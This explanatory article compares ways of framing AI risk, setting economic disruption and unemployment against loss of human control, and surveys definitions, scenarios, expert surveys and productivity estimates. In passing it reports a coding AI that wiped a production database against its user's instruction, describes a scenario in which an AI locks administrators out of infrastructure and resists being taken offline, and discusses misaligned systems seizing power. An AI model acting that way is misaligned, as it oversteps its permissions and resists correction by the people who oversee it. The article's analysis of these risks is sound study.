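# Economic disruption or loss of human control: the dispute over how to describe AI risk

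## What are the competing ways of describing AI risk?

Many researchers, officials and company executives regard advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as dangerous, but they disagree about what the main danger is. Some worry most about economic harm: lost jobs, falling pay, and wealth going to whoever owns the machines. Others worry about political power held by too few people, and others about weapons and war. A fourth group fears that people will lose control of AI systems altogether and may not survive. These descriptions overlap, and one person can hold several of them. People still argue over them because each suggests different laws, research and government departments.

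The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, raised both the economic worry and the worry about control in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023. The institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments," contained four questions, including "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The other two concerned machine-made propaganda and nonhuman minds that might replace people. The institute also listed separate remedies: public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

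Mass unemployment and loss of human control are each conceivable without the other. In one scenario, AI does all the paid work, but everyone lives on a generous public income and elected governments can still correct the systems or switch them off. In another, a single system escapes its operators' control and seizes decisive power while most people still have jobs. The definitions cannot settle how likely either scenario is, or whether mass unemployment would itself weaken human control. Naver, a South Korean internet company, makes the same distinction in its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes Naver's definition of loss of control as severe disempowerment of the human species, which the company places far beyond the effects of present-day automation.

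Later campaigners handled economic disruption and loss of control in different ways. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts that two months after the letter, hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That sentence did not mention jobs. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, first issued in October 2025, came with a much longer list of dangers. The list in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) begins with economic displacement, continues with civil liberties and national security, and ends with human extinction.

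Signatures on such documents are weak evidence of what the signatories fear most. The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its staff had written the letter with a few outside experts, and conceded that not every signatory agreed with all of it. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed both the letter and the later call for a ban, but his signatures don't show which danger he had in mind.

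### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do about all the cognitive work humans can. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Usage varies a little. The institute's FAQ, for example, describes AGI as competitive with humanity's best at almost any task, which is a higher bar than matching an ordinary worker.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. A sales system that learns to mislead customers because misled customers buy more is a small-scale example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on extinction risk, argues that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe people out, either on purpose or as a side effect of doing something else (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*).

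None of this requires a conscious machine, although writers often bring up consciousness. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied loss of control to machine sentience, self-awareness or some other inner state. They criticise that literature as speculative. The criticism seems fair for the papers that make this connection, but it has less force against an argument that relies only on capability and misalignment.

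An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanence distinguishes it from the much smaller events that many surveys call "catastrophes", and readers who miss the difference will mistake those surveys' numbers for estimates of extinction risk.

The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to people for their work. If a country earns 100 and pays out 60 in wages, the labour share is 60 per cent. If AI doubles the country's income to 200 while wages stay at 60, the share drops to 30 per cent. The labour share can therefore fall without anyone becoming poorer, but a fall is a sign of who is gaining.

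In early 2023, GPT-4 mostly answered questions in text. By the end of 2026, the strongest models work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps and operate a computer to carry them out, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of the research there, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. The methods for aligning and monitoring these systems remain imperfect.

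### What a framing is, and why governments care

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, diagnosis of its cause, moral judgement or remedy.

Entman illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. With this wording, 72 per cent chose the first programme. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the first programme, only 22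 per cent chose it.

The parallel with AI is loose, since the two descriptions of the disease programmes were equivalent, while "mass unemployment" and "extinction" are different events. Another of Entman's examples, a set of survey questions about AIDS, is closer. Most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported compulsory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations were real, and the wording determined which one people weighed.

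Policy scholars study how framing affects what happens inside government. In *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, Ulnicane (2022) draws on Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who treated policy frames as stories about what needs fixing and how to fix it. She also cites the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who warns that analysts should also look for what a frame leaves out.

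Tobacco is the best-documented case. *The Global Tobacco Control 'Endgame'* (Cairney and Mamudu, 2014) draws on more than 300 interviews in 39 countries. Where governments saw tobacco as a product with economic value, finance and trade departments took the lead, consulted the cigarette companies and paid attention to jobs, exports and tax revenue. Where governments came to see it as an epidemic, health departments led, ministers listened to doctors, and evidence of illness mattered most. China still had the older arrangement when the paper was written. A state monopoly supplied 8 to 11 per cent of government revenue, an economic development agency ran tobacco policy, and the health ministry had little say.

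How a problem is measured can matter as much as which ministry handles it. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) gives the example of US civil rights policy, which changed significantly once officials accepted statistical proof of discrimination instead of requiring proof that a particular person had intended it.

The tobacco research cannot isolate how much the framing itself achieved. Cairney and Mamudu describe five changes that reinforce one another, including falling smoking rates and official acceptance of the science. These changes were also slow. According to the chronology in *The UK* (Cairney, Studlar and Mamudu, 2012), the first major research on smoking and health in Britain appeared in 1950, and Parliament banned tobacco advertising in 2002.

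The way people describe AI risk already affects which evidence they collect. A labour ministry that sees AI as a jobs problem will study wages and vacancies, while a safety agency that sees it as a control problem will test whether a model deceives its evaluators. Each could do its work perfectly and miss what the other is looking for, because a low unemployment rate doesn't show whether a system will resist being switched off. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI into their premises, maps the dispute over jobs separately from the dispute over extinction. For the extinction dispute, it analyses the investor Marc Andreessen and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and traces much of their disagreement to whether arguments for existential risk contain any testable claims. Disputes about job losses seldom stall over testability, because both sides accept employment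 figures as a test.

### Four framings

The table sorts the descriptions by what people expect AI to damage. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead sort by attitude, comparing believers in existential risk with accelerationists, who want AI built faster, and with critical scholars, who list labour exploitation alongside surveillance and racial bias as present-day harms. They read one manifesto for each camp, so their classification rests on very few texts.

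| Framing | What AI harms | How the harm arises | Can people reverse it? | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Jobs, income, equality or growth | Firms replace workers with AI, and the gains go to the owners of AI | Mostly, through taxes and transfers, though ruined careers recover slowly | Income support, retraining, redistribution, competition policy |
| Political | Democracy, civil liberties, the balance of power within a country | A few companies or officials use AI to gain power that nobody else can check | Yes, while courts and elections still work; perhaps not afterwards | Antitrust law, transparency rules, limits on state surveillance |
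| Military | Lives, and stability between states | States or armed groups use AI for weapons and cyberattacks, or escalate faster than leaders can think | Treaties can end an arms race; nothing brings back the dead | Arms control, deterrence, limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Existential | Human survival, or human control over civilisation | Misaligned systems take power, or people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them | No | Safety research, limits or a ban on the most powerful systems |

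The rows overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, treats economic disruption, military escalation and concentrated power as overlapping channels, and notes that disruption in one area can weaken the institutions that manage another. It also distinguishes evidence that a mechanism is harmful from evidence that it could reach a permanent end point. A study showing that AI lowers wages supports the first row, but getting from there to the last row would take further steps, each requiring its own evidence.

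Specialists treat the rows as separate risks when asked to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks, conducted in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Even assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030: inequality and unemployment, power centralisation, weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, and environmental harm. The first three fit the economic, political and military rows. "Dangerous capabilities" only roughly matches the existential row, because it covers deliberate misuse as well as misaligned systems.

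The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths, 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one per cent of annual US output. A bad recession would cost many times that, and the country would recover. The result is therefore evidence that experts take all these dangers seriously, but it provides very little evidence about which of them could be permanent.

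The wording of a survey question also affects how respondents rank the risks. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a smaller Delphi study on European policy, asked about risks to democratic societies, which encourages political answers. In its panel, 55 per cent were especially concerned about concentration of power and 32 per cent about economic disruption.

Of the table's columns, reversal probably divides the camps most. If a society can withdraw a technology or repair the damage later, it can risk learning by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument the economist Joshua Gans has built on this point. Many harms, including the replacement of workers, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, so pausing a reversible rollout mainly delays the lesson. With an irreversible rollout, that lesson may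 come too late to use. Much of the dispute between the economic and existential framings is about whether AI's rollout is reversible.

### Two meanings of "economic framing"

"Economic framing" can mean the belief that AI's main danger is to jobs, income, equality or growth. It can also mean the method of analysing any harm, including extinction, with economic tools such as incentives, prices and cost-benefit analysis. It is clearer to keep "economic framing" for the belief and call the method "economic analysis".

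*Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Goldfarb 2024), a lecture by an economist at the University of Toronto, applies economic analysis to all four questions in the open letter. On the question about automating away all the jobs, one slide reads "Wrong question!" Goldfarb asked instead whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time and whether society can find a stable and fair distribution of income. On the question about nonhuman minds that might replace us, Goldfarb quoted an argument that humans start out owning some of the things that are in limited supply. If the law forbade them to transfer these, they could go on using them however high the price rose, and so keep a separate place to live. This argument treats human survival as a matter of ownership, and it assumes that the machines, or whoever runs them, would respect the law.

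The journal version, *Pause artificial intelligence research?* (2024), reports that economic models leave no doubt that there will be jobs, but substantial ambiguity about inequality. Economic modelling therefore does not commit anyone to the usual fear about jobs, and here it led an economist to set that fear aside while still worrying about inequality.

Gans (2024) observes that economists who study innovation usually worry that people develop and adopt new technology too slowly, whereas the call for a pause in AI development rested on the worry that they were moving too quickly. An economist may bring the usual worry about slowness to a discussion of extinction without noticing it.

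Someone can also hold the economic framing without using economic methods. A translator who wants AI kept out of publishing because her work gives shape to her life holds that framing, but may have no use for a model of the labour market. Conversely, an economist may consider extinction the greatest danger and calculate how much income society should give up to reduce it. The complaint that "economists underrate AI risk" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that economists look only at wages and output, which they could correct by adding extinction to the list of harms. It may instead mean that weighing costs and benefits is the wrong method when everything is at stake, and adding extinction to the list would not answer that objection.

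## When does economic disruption become loss of control?

Economic disruption means large changes in jobs, wages, ownership and industries that existing institutions struggle to absorb. Loss of control means that humans collectively can no longer steer or correct AI systems or the institutions that run on them. Disruption becomes loss of control when people can no longer do anything effective about it. No set number of job losses or amount of financial loss marks that point.

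Many published definitions draw the line elsewhere, mostly because they differ about what people would be losing control *of*.

### Control of AI, or control of outcomes

Official definitions of loss of control usually concern control of an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the leading ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, uses a narrower definition, which covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader one, which would include a system that merely departs from its operators' rules.

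A coding system recently wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording counts this as loss of control, but the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording doesn't, because the user easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such small events, since the code is about "systemic" risks that could significantly affect the whole European market.

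Mass unemployment would not count as loss of control under the EU wording or the *International AI Safety Report*'s. If firms replace 40 per cent of their workers with AI that does exactly what the firms tell it, nobody has lost the ability to direct the AI or shut it down.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The result also can't be a foregone conclusion, so people don't control the sunrise even though they want the sun to rise and it does. On this account, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. One of the paper's examples is Klarna, a payments company that lost control of the quality of its customer service. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and the company drastically slowed its hiring of service staff. Quality then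 fell, especially on unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire.

According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control must be able to set and change goals, and needs a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it. They also need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, known in cybernetics as "requisite variety", and the people or systems that work for them must pursue compatible goals. AI can damage any of these four things. For example, a court whose judges are all human still loses capacity if it receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check.

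The drawback of such a broad definition is that missing a train counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept this, but reply that one must always ask who has lost control and at what level. A translator replaced by AI has lost control over how she earns a living, though her country may not have lost control of anything. They compare this to the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because the iceberg opened five. Small losses of control sometimes stay small and sometimes lead to the failure of the whole system, and counting ruined careers will not show which is happening.

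NAVER's framework (2024) used "loss of control" only for severe disempowerment of the human species. The Korean text is more explicit than the English and excludes existing automation by definition. The company planned to check its most advanced systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Separating economic disruption from loss of control is sensible, but a definition cannot show that automation would never lead to disempowerment. In a post that August, NAVER itself warned that people might leave decision-making to AI altogether, which seems very close to complete automation.

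NAVER has since abandoned the distinction. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (July 2026) builds only on the misuse risks in the earlier version and has no loss-of-control category. It does list "economic value" as one of three things the company promises to protect, along with physical safety and freedom from unjust discrimination.

### Can money measure it?

Stix and colleagues wanted a scale that officials could use. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then graded each scenario on two measures. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. The result is a scale with three grades:

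- *Deviation* covers events that cause limited harm and are easy to contain, such as the deleted database.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios came out as bounded and four as strict.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from American emergency planning. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led an assessment of which incidents were serious enough to count as national-level events. An earthquake or flood qualified if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. A cyberattack on data needed $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They set the top of the scale at $550 trillion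 and converted damage into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(damage in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase in damage adds about 7 points.

Economic cost is a reasonable measure of how bad a destructive event is, but it can't show whether the event was a loss of control. Researchers have studied the costs of blackouts, wars and pandemics for decades, and a dollar figure lets an official compare an AI accident with a hurricane. But an ordinary recession with no AI involved would pass this threshold, as well as the $100 billion one in the expert survey described earlier. Stix and colleagues' threshold works only because they had already used the written definitions to discard everything that wasn't a loss of control.

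Persistence is a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues could not price it separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both measures. As a result, a brief but very expensive event scores higher for persistence than a permanent one that costs little.

They concede that money may not be a perfect proxy, and suggest that later researchers try health or wellbeing. Those measures would also miss people who are healthy and contented but powerless. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost and the damage comes later. If they are right, a scale based on damage will detect such cases too late.

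### Sudden and cumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to existential catastrophe. The *decisive* route is a huge, abrupt event. For example, a misaligned superintelligence might acquire computing power, use it to gain control of factories and power grids, and become harder to stop with each step. The *accumulative* route consists of many smaller harms, none of them existential, that weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

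Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have appeared, since AI systems even maintain themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a proper basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and hackers use household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

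In this story, unemployment uses up the money, trust and patience that people would need to get through a blackout, but it does not destroy civilisation by itself. This is more modest and more plausible than the claim that AI will take people's jobs and then take control.

The argument is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but it is little evidence that the world can't recover from them, because economies did recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, cites an earlier argument that a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.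 Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential, and the story supports that reading much better.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that real societies are complicated, and that the right response is to monitor the harms better and use computer simulations to study how they combine. That is fair, but researchers still have to build those simulations, and until they do, the 2040 story is a thought experiment without probabilities.

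The distinction still matters for regulation. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks need central oversight, modeled on nuclear weapons controls. Accumulative risks, on this view, need many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system.

Both routes end in an obvious disaster. People might also lose control without any disaster, as in the dividend society described below.

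### Four test cases

| Case | Who can still correct the outcome? | Can people undo it? | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment: 40 per cent of workers have no job, but democracy works | Voters and the governments they elect | Mostly, though many careers won't recover | The unemployed and their families |
| Dividend society: everyone lives well on dividends, but no human decision changes society's course | No human | Not unless the AI systems allow it | Nobody, in money terms |
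| Seized state: a small group uses AI to take over a government | The group | Perhaps, if the group splits or outsiders intervene | Almost everyone else in the country |
| Escaped system: an AI system evades all correction, and employment hasn't changed | Nobody, as far as that system goes | It depends on what the system can reach | Possibly nobody yet |

Forty per cent unemployment would be a terrible economic failure, far worse than the roughly 25 per cent the United States reached in 1933. But it would not be a loss of control, provided that a government elected on a promise to tax the owners of AI could actually tax them. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, a similar share of jobs has been lost, and the remedy has failed because companies and politicians blocked it. One can reasonably doubt that democracy would keep working for long under such strain. If it stopped working, the country would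 belong in a different row of the table.

The dividend society is the hardest case for anyone who thinks of AI risk as economic, because nearly all its economic indicators look excellent. Output is high and nobody is poor, although the labour share has collapsed to about zero. Yet by Chin and colleagues' definition, people there have lost control of their society, because they have no influence over the income they receive. They can still choose where to live and whom to marry, but they could do nothing if the dividends began to shrink or if they came to think the whole arrangement was wrong.

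Grey and Segerie class the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk, alongside extinction. They put mass unemployment a step lower, among catastrophes that can affect billions of people but usually allow recovery. They also discuss "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing worthwhile left to do. This is a separate problem from powerlessness, because people in a society that lives on dividends could find happiness and purpose in painting, for example, and still have lost control.

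Many people might accept such a life, and they wouldn't obviously be wrong to. Delegating decisions to AI becomes loss of control when people can no longer take those decisions back, even if they originally agreed to delegate them and still like the results.

Definitions that concern only the machine overlook whether people collectively keep control of AI, as the seized state shows. The AI there works perfectly, and the group can direct it, modify it and shut it down, so under the EU wording nobody has lost control, though the citizens would disagree. Still, a takeover of one country does not mean that humanity has lost control, since dictators die, their allies fall out, and other governments remain free to act. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a coup in a single state would not usually meet that standard.

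An escaped AI system that had not yet caused any economic damage would not register on Stix and colleagues' scale, but how much control humanity has lost depends on what the system can do next. In one scenario they graded, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually pull the systems offline despite the AI's resistance, so the event counts as bounded. A more capable AI might be able to stop them. Companies have made few preparations for either outcome. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the 12 policies it covered, most of which described research directions instead of safeguards.

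### Did anyone have control to begin with?

All of this assumes that people have some control over civilisation now. Chin and colleagues report that some writers deny this. Lee argued in 2021 that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. Watson and Brezovec, who draw on the sociology of social systems, wrote in 2025 that control is a fantasy that is collapsing. In their view, politics and public debate follow their own rules, and outsiders can disturb them but never control them.

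Nobody chose to have the 2008 financial crisis, and nobody could call it off. Chin and colleagues themselves describe humanity as having no central authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of steering itself.

The best reply is that control of a civilisation has always meant that people collectively influence what happens and can correct their mistakes, without anyone having to be in command. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually begun to recover, even though no one was in charge of humanity. Chin and colleagues also point out that Watson and Brezovec recommend watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it. That is very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control, so the dispute is partly about how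 to use the word.

Every society has failures, so for Chin and colleagues a society keeps control, in the sense that matters, as long as it can recover from them. They borrow this idea from the mathematics of stability. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, while one balanced on top of an upturned bowl keeps rolling away. In this analogy, epidemics and lost elections are pushes.

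This reply refutes the claim that there is nothing to lose, because a species with weak influence over its future can still lose that influence entirely.

It is less successful at showing how much there is to lose. The ozone layer is a favorable example, because only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it and they could develop substitutes. Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a goal that much of humanity set for itself, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. Influence is also shared very unevenly. Someone living under a dictatorship has almost no say in the course of society today, and might see the dividend society as a clear improvement.

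No one can measure people's collective influence, either. If governments tried to restrain AI companies over the next few years and failed, that could be an early sign that people were losing control. It could equally be the kind of political failure that governments have always had and have often corrected later.

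## What is the case for treating AI risk as economic?

The case for the economic framing starts with the fact that statistical offices measure jobs and wages every month, while nobody can measure people's collective influence over civilisation. Anyone can check a forecast about jobs against those figures, but years of good behaviour would not refute a prediction that some future system will behave well until it is strong enough to seize power. Economists can also study the effects of two centuries of earlier machines, and governments have tried ways of helping people who lose their jobs.

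Someone who treats AI risk as economic can accept nearly everything the AI companies predict about capability and still regard the result as a problem of distribution. In a survey of the debate about work, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs making up for all the losses. The economist Anton Korinek, also quoted there, thinks labour could become optional for the economy. In a policy paper, Anthropic expects that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, growth will need little encouragement and the central challenge will be sharing the gains widely.

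### What the figures show so far

US unemployment was a historically low 4.1 per cent in September 2026 and productivity had not surged, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Chinese report of a discussion at Harvard between the economists Jason Furman and Peter McCrory. McCrory, who works for Anthropic, used a "J-curve" to explain why impressive models had so little visible effect on the statistics. Companies first pay to reorganise themselves and to gather data held behind internal firewalls, and they earn the money back later, if at all. Many are still in the expensive trial phase, so for now AI may lower their profits.

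McCrory calculated from the tasks people give Anthropic's models that current AI, used as it is today, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. That would be a large change, since the Congressional Budget Office's long-run forecast is for total growth of only 1.7 per cent. But the estimate is extrapolated from time saved on individual tasks, it comes from a company that sells the product, and national statistics don't show the gain yet. McCrory also found that the heaviest users are well paid and highly skilled, and so expects AI to widen pay gaps.

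The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that after generative AI spread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Older people in the same occupations were hardly affected. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark, but the drop was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI than at firms that hadn't. If AI had caused the drop, one would expect the adopters to account for most of it. Davis found that employment in exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations has been broadly stable.

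This dispute is healthy because one team can check another's proposed cause against firms' records in a different country, and either team could turn out to be wrong. But after several years of good data, researchers still can't agree on whether AI is responsible, so even observable economic effects can be hard to trace to AI.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three courses the US economy could take up to 2030. According to the summary in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), under modest change AI does 4 per cent of the economy's tasks and output is 1.6 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. Under substantial change, AI does 12 per cent of tasks, output is 8.3 per cent higher, and unemployment is 4.6 per cent. Under extreme change, AI does nearly a third of tasks, output is 32 per cent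 higher, and unemployment approaches 12 per cent.

In that extreme scenario, the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. People in office and professional jobs earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, but people in all other jobs earn 34 per cent more, because the country is richer and the model includes no robots that compete with workers such as electricians. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they point out that almost all the divergence between them comes after 2027. The muted effects so far therefore fit the early part of the extreme scenario as well as they fit a world in which AI stays economically modest. A government that relies on the unemployment rate to distinguish between the scenarios will find out late which one it is in.

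### Precedents and tested remedies

Past technologies generally took longer to change the economy than their inventors expected. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. It argues that people should stop picturing AI as a separate species, but it does not claim that AI's effects will be small.

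Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks AI today has powerful models but too few good applications, a problem he also sees in the history of dictation software. In an essay published in July, available in Chinese translation as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he recalls that Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95 per cent accuracy in 1997. Corporate takeovers, a badly chosen market and incompatible software then kept most consumers from benefiting for about two decades.

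Economists rely heavily on this record when they forecast. Karger and colleagues asked five groups about the US economy: academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a proven record, and the general public. In every group the median respondent expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent around 2030, somewhat above the official forecasts. The researchers then described a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, economists expected growth of only about 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent. The expert groups attributed roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

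Those changes are large but have historical parallels. The United States grew about that fast after the Second World War, and had a similar share of adults at work before women took paid jobs in large numbers. The respondents may have been too cautious about the technology. In the survey's "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. The best models of late 2026 often finish tasks of that length, so this scenario already looks too slow, at least for software.

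AI might also differ from the precedents in how much work it leaves for people. Tractors and spreadsheets took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others to move to, but AGI, by definition, could do those too. The record of past machines is good evidence about AI that falls short of AGI, but it becomes much weaker evidence as AI approaches that level.

The same limit applies to the remedies. One of the best-tested is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. They compared people just on either side of an eligibility line, who should be alike in other respects. According to Karger and colleagues, eligible workers spent nearly four fewer months unemployed and earned over $18,000 more in total.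 By the researchers' accounting, the scheme paid for itself.

Few proposals for reducing the risk of extinction are supported by a result like that. But wage insurance works by making a lower-paid job worth taking, so it can help only if such jobs exist. Economists in the survey seem to expect that they will. Nearly 72 per cent of them favoured retraining for workers affected by AI, 37 per cent favoured a universal basic income, and only 14 per cent favoured guaranteeing everyone a job. The general public supported both the targeted and the sweeping programmes.

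### Acemoglu's multiplication

Several economists have tried to calculate AI's effects directly. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy benefits the whole in proportion to that part's size. If bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of the economy and AI makes it 10 per cent cheaper, the economy gains about 0.2 per cent. Estimating AI's total effect therefore requires knowing what fraction of tasks it affects and how much it saves on each.

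Acemoglu's result is a gain in *total factor productivity*, meaning the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
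| Share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

In the first column, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, too small to distinguish from the noise in the national accounts. No input in the second column differs from the first by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so the result is ten times as large.

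The formula is an approximation, but it holds up surprisingly well even for large changes, where approximations tend to fail. The MIT Stone Center multiplied out the inputs from Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and got a gain of 14.4 per cent over six years, against 13.4 per cent in their full simulation. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about the inputs, which are guesses about what AI will be able to do and how many firms will choose to use it.

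*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects that the formula leaves out the most important channel, which is that AI might speed up research and so raise growth year after year, instead of making a fixed list of tasks cheaper. Even a modest shift, with more fields of science relying on computing, could double the rate of productivity growth. This is a fair objection to a paper on the macroeconomics of AI. But when Korinek and colleagues added a research channel to their own model, it raised labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because physical work still held up research. They concede that their estimate is probably too low, since they omitted some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

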